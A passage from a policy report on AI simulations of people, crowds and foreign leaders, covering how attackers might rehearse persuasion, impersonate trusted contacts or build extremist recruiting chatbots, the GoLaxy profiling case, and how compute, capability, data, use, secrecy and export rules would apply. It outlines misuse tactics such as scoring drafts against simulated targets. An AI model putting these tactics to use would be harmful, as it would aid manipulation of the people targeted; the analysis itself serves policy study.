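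### Rehearsing a message

The scoring method in the table is the closest published equivalent to trying a message on a simulated target. The 2025 team trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The scoring model predicts only a number, not the listener's answer, but an attacker could also use a full simulation to choose among drafts.

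Rehearsal helped the weaker models most. It raised the effect of one small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that rehearsal helped commercial models less because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice. All these models are now old, but if the pattern holds, rehearsal will help an attacker running a free model on a laptop more than one with access to the best models.

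Someone spreading propaganda to a large audience can easily test it without a simulation by posting ten versions and counting the clicks. Testing on a simulated audience is quicker and hides the failed versions from the platform's moderators. Companies already sell simulated audiences to legitimate customers, though *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) cautions that these have not been shown to match the range of views among real people. An attacker with one target and one chance can't run a live test, so a simulation would be most valuable in that case, but its accuracy would also be hardest to check.

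### Predicting crowds and defenders

Simulations can predict some differences of opinion within a population. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built simulated respondents from 1,271 people who had taken a local survey in 2025, and registered predictions for 22 new questions before anyone had answered them. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71. It did even better at predicting which questions would divide city residents from suburban residents of the surrounding county, with a correlation of 0.88.

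An attacker who wanted to provoke unrest in a city could use such a ranking to choose a divisive issue. A local journalist could probably name the same issue, so the simulation would mainly help in places the attacker doesn't know. Even there, it would be predicting what people tell a pollster, which is weak evidence of whether they will riot.

Predicting how defenders will respond is harder. Li and colleagues gave simulated computer users a fixed list of actions to choose from, and they still did poorly on tests of security behaviour. A real security team can also take actions that the attacker did not think to list.

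An attacker could also reverse the roles in the George Mason wargame and have a commercial chatbot play NATO instead of Russia. This would need no secret data and would produce a plausible sequence of moves. A retired officer could also play NATO, but a model could play hundreds of games overnight. The simulated NATO's moves would be as hard to validate as the simulated Russia's, and it is still only a prediction that attackers will use such games to plan real attacks.

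### Imitating someone the target trusts

In the 2026 experiments, persuaders and listeners were strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. An impostor mistaken for a friend or a commanding officer starts with that trust.

A general model that copies someone's style may be enough for a brief deception, because the victim of a routine-looking request has little reason to test what the sender believes. Belief emulation becomes useful if the impostor has to keep up the deception for weeks and answer unexpected questions as the real person would. It is not known whether today's simulations could do this, since Park's team never tested them on friends of the people being simulated.

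Seeming trustworthy does not always change what people do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers varied an AI fundraiser's emotional language and personality. This changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on donations. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found that when people debated with GPT-5, appeals to authority, such as citing a doctor, were associated with less persuasion. This is only a correlation from 32 conversations, although the same pattern appeared in 750 earlier debates. Both results concern strangers, and impersonating someone the target already trusts could work much better.

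### Extremist recruiters

*When AI Agents Recruit*, Yeo's article from a Singaporean security institute, reports no current evidence that extremist groups use chatbots in an organised way to radicalise people. The known cases involve people using chatbots on their own. Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II, had formed a romantic attachment to a chatbot that encouraged him. In 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots reinforced existing beliefs, because such products tend to agree with their users.

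These cases are the nearest thing to demonstrated harm in this area, and they involved chatbots that agreed with lonely users; none required an accurate simulation of an extremist. The danger from chatbots built to recruit extremists is still only predicted. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses a warning by Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, that terrorists could create chatbots to draw users into extremism.

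A simulation could give a recruiting chatbot the manner of a particular recruiter. Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of the Islamic State, won followers on Facebook and Telegram through an informal style and an air of religious authority. Recruiting this way took him a lot of time, but a chatbot with his manner could talk to thousands of people at once. The manifestos and testimonies that James and Brahimi would use to help defenders could also help an attacker make such a chatbot.

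Even a perfect imitation would have to reach potential recruits. Yeo thinks persuasive skill can't secure that first contact, because the chatbot needs accounts on the platforms people use. He therefore proposes banning AI agents from contacting people first and from running invented personas on the open web.

### GoLaxy's profiles

Influence operations already collect the kind of data a simulation would need. The best-documented example is GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose internal papers became public in August 2025. Defense One (2025) reports that a research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, and that there is no public confirmation of direct government control. Researchers at Vanderbilt University who studied the papers said GoLaxy had run influence campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan.

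According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the papers show that GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. In Taiwan, according to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), it had profiles of over 5,000 accounts and charts of government institutions that recorded their political leanings and attitude to China. The Record reports that the company scraped millions of data points from social media, used them to build psychological profiles, and wrote tailored messages with generative AI.

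How well any of this worked is much less certain. A New York Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database shows that the claim that GoLaxy can aim propaganda precisely at individuals comes from the company's own documents. A firm that wants government contracts has reason to exaggerate. GoLaxy's active campaigns seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific, so the American profiles show preparation but not an attack. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan. Axios could not verify the documents at the time, but Goldstein and Benson have since published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*, so outsiders can now examine it.

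A model can use a profile of what a senator has said and whom she follows to write to her, but to rehearse the message, GoLaxy would need a simulation that replies as she would. The reports describe profiling and tailored messages, so the GoLaxy case is good evidence that attackers want to know their targets individually, but weak evidence that simulating those targets makes propaganda more effective.

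GoLaxy is not the only such firm. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes for-profit companies that help the Chinese Communist Party influence opinion abroad through social media. Hackenburg's team notes that covert operations elsewhere reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. These conversations require only an ordinary chatbot.

### Whether personal data are the scarce ingredient

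If anyone can obtain a general model, protecting data about the targets might do more good than controlling access to the model. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) make a version of this argument about military intelligence, surveillance and targeting in *Mind the Gap*. They point out that AI software and hardware are familiar and widely available, and that training data is what distinguishes one system from another. Limits on computing power or on the release of model weights would therefore leave much of the danger in place, because personal data could still be used for surveillance. They recommend removing personal data from the training of commercial models. Their argument concerns finding and tracking people, which depends more directly on facts about individuals than persuasion does.

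Khlaaf and colleagues also say that commercial models already contain a great deal of personal information. If so, that information is no longer scarce for people who appear often in the training data. In the George Mason game, an off-the-shelf chatbot played a recognisable, if flawed, Russia, which is some evidence that the same is true for governments. A general model contains information about how a famous leader talks in public and what his movement claims to stand for, but little about his private fears, and what it contains may be out of date.

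The general model may have no information about obscure people, such as a colonel or a junior official. Personal data about them are scarce, so someone who steals a personnel file or private messages gains details that no public model provides.

The most valuable data for mass persuasion may be records of how audiences responded to different messages, rather than personal data. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used records from Upworthy, a news site that had shown different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers. Models were asked which of two headlines had drawn more clicks. A small open-weight model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, but 86.5% of the time after fine-tuning on the click records. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model without that training, was right 72.1% of the time. Even a fine-tuned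 model with 0.6 billion weights, which takes up about 1.2 gigabytes, beat every leading model that was only prompted.

The records showed only how many people saw and clicked each headline, with no information about individual readers, so the improvement came from knowing how an audience had responded in the past. Suppose that one headline would draw 12 clicks per thousand readers and another would draw 8. Choosing between them by coin toss would average 10 clicks per thousand, compared with 10.9 using Opus 5.5 and 11.5 using the trained model.

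Jung and An work for a company, Sigmine. Clicking a headline is also very different from changing one's politics. Their results varied with the behaviour they tried to predict. On a different set of news clicks, a prompted model given each reader's history did as well as a trained one, so personal data can sometimes replace response records. No method that relied on text alone predicted how long people watched videos much better than chance.

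The UK AI Security Institute's policy already prevents Hackenburg's team from sharing most of the 2026 transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts that record how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train persuasion models.

### When a simulation misleads its own user

An attacker who rehearses on a poor simulation may learn the wrong tactics. Moore and colleagues tested five leading models and a simple script as persuaders on simulated listeners. The script repeated a single sentence saying that the disputed claim was true or false. It ranked second of the six when an ordinary chatbot played the listener, and first when the chatbot also had a list of the listener's related beliefs. In one conversation, the script shifted the simulated listener's position on internet censorship by 89 percentage points, whereas a proper argument from GPT-5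 shifted it by less than one.

The script came last against a third kind of simulated listener, in which a program tracked several connected beliefs and updated them after each message. An AI judge rated this simulation as more human, but it was hardly better at predicting particular people, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145 for the ordinary chatbot. The human participants had all talked with GPT-5, so nobody checked whether real people would resist the script, though it seems safe to assume they would.

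Averages can hide such errors. In *DiPS* (2026), a study of AI that urges residents to evacuate, volunteers playing the residents agreed to leave about as often overall as simulated residents did. But for some residents, the methods that had worked best in simulation did much worse than another method when volunteers played them. Someone who used the simulation to choose a method for each resident would have chosen a worse one for those residents.

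A propagandist who relies on an inaccurate simulation can discover the mistake within a day, when the posts fail, and change the next batch. An armed group that takes hostages because a simulated government gave in every time can't correct its mistake this way. If the real government sends in troops, the group fails and the hostages may die. With a more accurate simulation, the group might have decided not to try.

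## Deciding which models count as dangerous simulators

A government or company that wants to restrict dangerous simulators has to decide which systems the restriction covers. It could base that decision on the computing power used to train the model, what the model can do in tests, the data behind it, or what its users intend and what effect it has. The same system often counts as dangerous under one of these criteria but not another.

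### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is easy to measure, since the developer knows it and the owner of a data centre can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that this threshold did not measure whether a model could help with the cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear attacks that the order was meant to prevent.

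Chinese firms trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with US export rules. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of weights, on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

Those examples are not about simulation, but the argument applies to it even more strongly, because turning a general model into a simulator takes almost no computing. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text, that gives:

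6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

Training the model took about a sixteenth of the operations set as the threshold in Biden's order. Fine-tuning it on ten thousand statements by a foreign general, at 1,000 tokens each, adds 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the original amount, and a persona prompt adds no training operations.

Compute is also a poor guide to how well a model imitates people, since more capable models were not reliably much better at this in tests by Li's and Park's teams. A rule based on compute would cover the largest commercial chatbots, whatever people use them for, and miss a small model carefully fitted to one target.

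Gupta and Reddie would keep compute thresholds but have regulators adjust them after testing what models can do. If testers found that a dangerous application ran on a cluster of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds to match.

Gupta and Reddie also consider compute rules politically fragile. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that used training compute to decide which models to restrict. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that this happened because there was no agreed definition of the harm, so the debate became one about industrial advantage. They may be right, but a new administration could have dropped a harm-based rule just as quickly.

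### Measured capability

A capability threshold depends on how a model performs in tests. The nearest existing threshold for simulators is the "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

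Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which an AI tries to steer them, explicitly or not. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and look for changes in behaviour. They assess how well the manipulation works and how readily the model uses it.

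In such a test, the model talks to the person it might manipulate. An attacker who rehearses on a simulation instead has the model play the victim, and the real victim may never interact with it. Google's threshold covers changes in belief "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, it would not cover a simulator that helped a blackmailer choose a threat to make by telephone. It could cover a chatbot that tries out messages on a simulated target before sending the best one to the real person, since Google says it tries to test models with the kind of extra software that others are likely to add.

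The requirement of severe harm excludes more cases. Blackmailing one official, for example, could be very serious but fall short of severe harm. In some other areas, such as chemical and biological weapons, Google has a lower level for significant but not severe harm, but it has none for manipulation. Google also considers what other public models can do, so it may accept the release of a manipulative model if equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already available.

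Google makes these judgements itself. In the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk otherwise welcomes the update but criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

Since April 2025, OpenAI's main framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has tracked three areas of capability, none of which is persuasion. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI instead relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi finds this argument entirely unconvincing.

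Harmful manipulation does appear in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets Californian and European rules. The framework lists it as one of four systemic risks, along with cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI sets tiers of increasingly dangerous ability for the other three but not for manipulation, because it thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring could catch someone who rehearses propaganda on a hosted model, but OpenAI can't monitor an open-weight model on a private computer.

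OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August, so its treatment of persuasion may change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. These thresholds cover an AI system manipulating its own users or developers, but not a user manipulating other people with the system's help. Anthropic deals with other kinds of misuse in its Usage Policy.

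The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies to the practice, regardless of how capable the model is. The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is closer to the company frameworks, because developers who follow it assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI's framework, which is also its public summary under the Code, describes manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and influence operations. These rules might cover an attacker's simulation as a means of manipulation, but they would be much harder to apply to a defence ministry's. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

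None of the three companies lists simulating people or adversaries among its capability thresholds or risk categories. The only simulated adversaries in Google's framework are the attackers that its security testers imitate. A company that added such a category would first have to decide how to measure how accurately a model simulates a person or adversary.

### The data behind a simulation

A rule could instead restrict systems that contain certain data, such as intercepted conversations, stolen personnel files or extremist manuals. Sometimes the purpose is clear from the data, as in Gupta and Reddie's example of Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin made to train a model that finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Few datasets are so specific. Historians and content moderators collect the same manifestos as recruiters, and general-purpose models have probably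 learned from many of them already.

The builder knows what went into a system, but outsiders usually can't work it out from the weights. Gupta and Reddie would require firms with large private datasets to provide a representative sample for secure testing, so evaluators could see whether the data make dangerous tasks easier. For a simulation, evaluators could build one version with the sample and one without, then compare the two versions' predictions. An intelligence agency would probably refuse to give its reporting to outsiders, but its own cleared staff could run the comparison.

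Sensitive data are not always the most useful. Detailed personal answers barely improved the accuracy of Peng's twins, whereas Jung and An's anonymous click records greatly improved a small model's predictions. A rule based on how private the data are would restrict Peng's twins but not Jung and An's model.

### Intended use and effect

Gupta and Reddie propose defining AI weaponisation by its effects. Their definition covers any AI system that someone deliberately uses to do physical, digital or psychological harm, or to gain a decisive advantage over an opponent in a conflict. It also covers systems that merely have the "objective immediate capability" to do these things, and systems that make it substantially easier for someone else to do them. Their examples of psychological harm include targeted propaganda on a scale designed to incite violence, and simulated official communications.

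A system can meet this definition through its capability alone, even if nobody intends harm. Gupta and Reddie include capability because intent is hard to prove and a rule based only on intent would not prevent enough harm. Their proposal therefore still depends on capability tests, but evaluators would test for particular harms and ignore the model's size.

To protect legitimate research, Gupta and Reddie require that the harm be immediate or achievable with "trivial modification". A crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets does not qualify. A general chatbot is much closer to qualifying, since anyone can make it play a foreign president by writing a paragraph of instructions. If the result were accurate enough to help an attacker, the chatbot would already meet the definition. Fine-tuning it on a movement's texts takes more skill, and Gupta and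 Reddie do not say exactly how much work still counts as trivial.

The definition could also include defensive simulations. Gupta and Reddie say the clause on decisive advantage can apply to intelligence analysis, so a simulation of a leader that gave one side such an advantage in a war would count as weaponised even if its owner had built it to prevent the war. That would not necessarily mean banning it, because they base their approach on the law of armed conflict, which permits many weapons but limits how armies use them.

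Under the proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would design the tests and run them on an isolated government research network. Each test would specify its data, measure of success, operating conditions and hardware. The proposal stresses that a test should show what a model can do, because a model that answers questions about chemical precursors may be unable to design a workable synthesis. Similarly, a chatbot might know a leader's biography perfectly and still predict his decisions badly.

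They sketch tests that involve designing toxic molecules, writing working cyberattacks, and recognising targets or coordinating autonomous systems. They mention tailored propaganda as a military danger but don't outline a test for it. A similar test for a simulated leader would have to show that the simulation helps someone manipulate or outmanoeuvre the real leader, and evaluators can't try that out.

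Providers can also judge use by reading what their customers ask for. Anthropic's new Usage Policy takes effect on 12 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?*, it prohibits concealing who is behind a message, amplifying content through fake accounts, and building tools for influence operations. Someone who simulated an electorate to rehearse covert propaganda would very probably break these rules, but an election authority that used the same simulation to find out which false rumours might spread would not.

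However, a request often does not reveal its purpose. A negotiator and a blackmailer might both ask what would make a minister back down. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) argues that governments face the same difficulty with one another, because general models are so easy to convert between civilian and military uses that the two are hard to tell apart at any point, from the inputs through to deployment. For example, a language model for customer support can be repurposed for intelligence analysis. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote the paper, worries that states will misread one another's intentions and escalate. Similarly, a government that discovers a foreign simulation of its president can't tell whether the owner wants to reassure him or coerce him.

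### Limits on how decision-makers use simulations

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) would leave the technology unrestricted but limit the conditions under which simulations may inform important decisions. In one of their examples, a simulated crowd at a large event could help planners improve an evacuation or help an attacker cause as much disruption as possible. A simulation of immigrants' behaviour could likewise improve public services or help a hostile government plan deportations. In each example, the two uses involve the same technology but differ in the user's power over the people simulated.

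One of Luo and colleagues' three preconditions is that officials should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Historical data about such groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a model can match the records well and still mislead. Luo and colleagues would not give these simulations a significant role in policy unless the builders involve the community in producing data, check the results against what its members report, and disclose which differences within the group the model can't capture.

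They also say that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Its members should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, then help validate it. Members should also receive a plain-language account of the results, and a formal chance to dispute it, before the results influence a recommendation. Asking for comments only after the simulation is finished would not be enough.

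The remaining precondition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose its scenarios and who validated it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the validation, and people affected by the resulting decision should have a way to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested each simulation, and to update those reports with what happens when people use it.

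These conditions suit a public agency planning services, but they don't stop an attacker, who needs no official approval to act on a simulation. Luo and colleagues expect policymakers to adopt the technology slowly, which would keep the community of developers and users small enough that even voluntary rules could work. That is less plausible for intelligence agencies, which already use simulated leaders and publish very little about them.

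### Consent from an adversary

Luo and colleagues do not discuss adversaries. A hostile leader would almost certainly refuse to be simulated, and asking him would reveal the project. If he agreed, he could give misleading answers. Requiring his consent would in practice prohibit simulating him.

Their reasoning does not clearly require his consent. They worry mainly about institutions that make decisions for people who have little power to object, but a head of state with an army has a great deal of power. His opponents also have a strong interest in understanding him before a crisis. Analysts have long written profiles of foreign leaders without permission, and a simulation does not obviously wrong a leader more than a written profile does.

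Civilians in his country have a much stronger claim to take part, even though a conflict may make it impossible to ask them. A simulated town may consist mostly of people who have threatened nobody, and a foreign military may use the results to decide what civilians hear or where to apply pressure. Emigrants and regional specialists could check some assumptions on their behalf, but they would be imperfect substitutes, since people who have fled a government may overestimate how much everyone else hates it.

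The warning about marginalised groups also applies to armed movements. A simulation of a movement's recruits could portray the whole community they come from as prone to violence. If an agency then used the simulation's estimates as a baseline for later models, the prejudice could persist long after people had forgotten where it came from.

Accountability is the easiest precondition to apply in secret. An agency can record who ordered a simulation and who chose the scenarios, and it can have a separate team with security clearance check the work. But it can't easily offer a remedy to outsiders, because a person it targets because of a simulated prediction will probably never learn that the simulation exists.

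### Three systems under the four tests

The first of three hypothetical systems is a general chatbot that its developer trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and offers through hosted access. The second is the 70-billion-weight open model from the earlier calculation, fine-tuned on ten thousand extremist texts. The third is a leader simulation in which an intelligence agency runs the same open model without fine-tuning, on an isolated network, with a persona prompt and a searchable archive of secret reports.

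Suppose there are four rules. The compute rule restricts models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the capability rule restricts models that persuade volunteers better than skilled humans do. The data rule restricts systems built on a special collection of secret or extremist material. The use rule restricts any system whose user intends to manipulate or harm people.

| System | Compute | Capability | Data | Use |
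|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Restricted | Probably restricted | Allowed | Depends on the user |
| Open model fine-tuned on extremist texts | Allowed | Unclear | Restricted | Restricted for a recruiter, allowed for a researcher |
| Leader simulation | Allowed | No valid test | Restricted | Allowed for avoiding war, restricted for blackmail |

The compute and data rules give opposite results for all three systems. The compute rule restricts only the chatbot, which nobody has fitted to a particular target, while the data rule restricts only the two specialised systems, including the researcher's copy of the extremist model.

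Whether a capability rule covers a leading chatbot depends on which ability the rule measures. Hackenburg's experiments suggest that such a chatbot would exceed a threshold for persuasion, but it might fall below a threshold for fidelity, because models still imitate individuals rather badly.

The extremist model might persuade very few ordinary volunteers and so pass the capability test. The danger is its effect on the few people who are already sympathetic, and researchers could not ethically expose them to a recruiting chatbot. A persuasion test is irrelevant to the leader simulation, because the simulation plays the person someone else wants to influence.

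Only the use rule treats the recruiter and the researcher differently when they have identical files. It is also the hardest to enforce here, because both can run the model on their own computers, where no provider sees what they ask. The agency's simulation is also hidden from outsiders, but the agency can keep its own record of who used it and why. Under Gupta and Reddie's broader definition, which also includes capability, the simulation could count as weaponised even if every recorded use was an attempt to avoid a war.

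A regulator could test general models before release and control specialised ones through their data. This would work reasonably well for the chatbot and the leader simulation, whose owners are easy to identify. It would be much less effective for the extremist model, because the developer of the original weights never sees the fine-tuning, and the person who did it has no reason to report it.

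## Secrecy rules and export controls applied to models

A government that wants to keep a simulation from its opponents can mark it secret or control its export. Secrecy rules mostly govern what the state holds. Export controls also bind private companies, but lawmakers designed them for goods and technical documents, and lawyers disagree about whether letting a foreigner use a chatbot counts as an export.

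### Models built on secret data

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, American officials may classify information if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced, and it must fall into a listed category such as military plans or intelligence sources. Anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over the marking, so a summary of a secret cable is also secret. The rule very probably covers a model fine-tuned on the cable too, because language models sometimes repeat training text word for word.

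The builder of an adapter has to keep the whole file as secret as the most secret item in its training set. Training on one tapped phone call slightly changes a great many of the adapter's numbers, so nobody can reliably remove what came from the call and release the rest. A censor can do this with a written profile by blacking out the paragraph that came from the call.

A simulation that searches an archive for each question is easier to handle than a fine-tuned one. Each document keeps its own marking, so the software can limit its search to documents the analyst is cleared to read, and the builder can remove a document later. An agency that expects to share a simulation with allies therefore has a good reason to avoid fine-tuning, even if it would produce a better imitation.

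Officials can also classify a collection of public items if the combination reveals something that the separate items do not. An agency might use this rule to classify a simulation that models a leader using only speeches and news reports, since the choice of material could show what the agency thinks motivates that leader.

The simulation's answers need protection as well. Suppose a simulated general says he would ignore an order from his defence minister, and the real general has said this only once, on the phone. If his government saw the answer, it could work out that someone had tapped the call. Answers can also expose what the agency does not know. An opponent with access could put the same 200 questions to the simulation and to the public model it was built on. If the answers match on 170 questions, the agency probably has little private information on those subjects. The other 30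 suggest which subjects its secret material covers.

An opponent who knows which evidence a simulation relies on can also mislead it. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack this month at 20%. In the past, the opponent called up reservists before 80% of its attacks, and in 10% of the months without one. If no call-up occurs, the simulation lowers the chance of an attack to:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 5%

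If the opponent learns this, it can attack without calling up reservists. Analysts who knew about the change would put the chance at about 22%, but the simulation would still give 5%. This risk is a strong argument for keeping the method secret as well as the data. The argument is weaker for a simulated population, because the residents of a town can't easily coordinate what they say to fool an analyst.

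### Why secrecy rules miss most private work

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials can classify a simulation that a contractor builds for the CIA, because it is produced for the government. If a company uses its own money to build a simulation of Vladimir Putin from his speeches, the order gives officials no power to classify it, however accurate it is.

Two older laws do apply to private work. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapons design no matter who worked it out, and the Invention Secrecy Act lets the government forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. Neither is much use against simulations, because a profile of a foreign leader is not weapons design and a builder can avoid the patent law by not applying for a patent. Congress could pass a new law that made accurate simulations secret from the start, but it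 would be hard to confine to software, since biographers and journalists also explain how leaders think.

### What counts as a controlled item

Export controls can apply to private developers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department runs a separate system for weapons and military services. Under either system, an exporter first has to determine whether the item is on a control list.

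About forty states coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the lists cover software that is listed by name or was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They cover technology only if it is "required" for such an item to reach its controlled performance. Basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail this test because they have so many uses. Training data is more likely to meet it if the data was selected and labelled for a military purpose.

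Neither the weights of a general-purpose chatbot nor an adapter that imitates a military general is required for any particular weapon. Export controls are more likely to cover the scenario software, because Wassenaar's munitions list includes software specially designed for military use to simulate military operational scenarios. A contractor that writes a wargame program for the Pentagon would probably need permission to send it abroad, while a company that sells a similar program for training business negotiators probably wouldn't.

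Export controls may also apply to the answers a hosted model gives. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an answer can be controlled technology, because the law defines technology by what the information is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine produced it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions. Each model produced information that would likely count as controlled weapons data in at least one category, although nobody built anything to check that the information was correct.

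Under this theory, if a chatbot gave a foreign user a working missile design, that would be an export, and the chatbot's developer would probably be the exporter. The theory fits simulation much less well, because a prediction that a minister will give in to a threat is not information needed to build or operate a controlled item, however useful it is to a blackmailer.

### Destination, end user and foreigners at home

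Whether an item needs a licence also depends on where it is going and who will use it. The same technology may need no licence for Canada but be forbidden to Russia. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need special permission to receive American items. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of the Chinese chip company Cambricon, which BIS listed for allegedly seeking American items to support China's military modernisation. BIS could try listing a propaganda company like GoLaxy too.

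A company that ships model weights on a drive can check the customer's name and address, but the provider of a hosted model has an account whose owner may have lied about both. Each answer could go to a different person, and the provider would need to know that person's nationality and location to tell whether a controlled answer needed a licence.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers model weights the clearest fit for export law. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

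It is much less clear whether ordinary use of a hosted model counts as a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer sees neither the weights nor the source code, and that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the version of a program that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes that version.

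This is a good legal argument, but it is less useful for judging the actual danger, since Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories already extract abilities from its models this way.

BIS's past advice also favours the providers. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treat remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote use under control, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

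### Published information and catch-all rules

Export law generally exempts published information, including open-weight models, and the exemption would usually cover a simulation adapter posted on a public website. A builder who needs a licence to send an adapter to one foreign laboratory could therefore avoid the requirement by publishing it for anyone to download, unless secrecy or munitions rules applied.

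A chatbot's answers do not automatically count as published information, even if the chatbot is open to the public. Just Security notes that each answer goes to one person, and that a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published.

Catch-all rules cover items that are not on any control list, based on how they will be used. An exporter needs a licence to send any American item abroad if it knows that the item will help to make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and so does deliberately avoiding the facts. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that certain transactions are too risky, and the company then needs a licence for them.

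Related rules restrict what Americans do, and CSET explains that they apply even if the model is foreign or free to download. In December 2022 Congress allowed BIS to extend these rules to support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service". This is the export power that best fits adversary simulation. Under such a rule, an American consultant who helped a foreign intelligence service simulate US senators could break the law even if the consultant used only a Chinese open-weight model and public speeches.

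When CSET described this power, the Biden administration had not said how or when it would use it. Even a broad rule would not apply to foreigners who build simulations abroad with foreign software, or to an American extremist working alone at home.

### The 2025 weights rule and the present one

The AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 framework whose withdrawal Gupta and Reddie discuss, put model weights on the control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and exempted open-weight models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) dates the formal repeal to November 2026, though some accounts treat the May 2025 announcement as the repeal.

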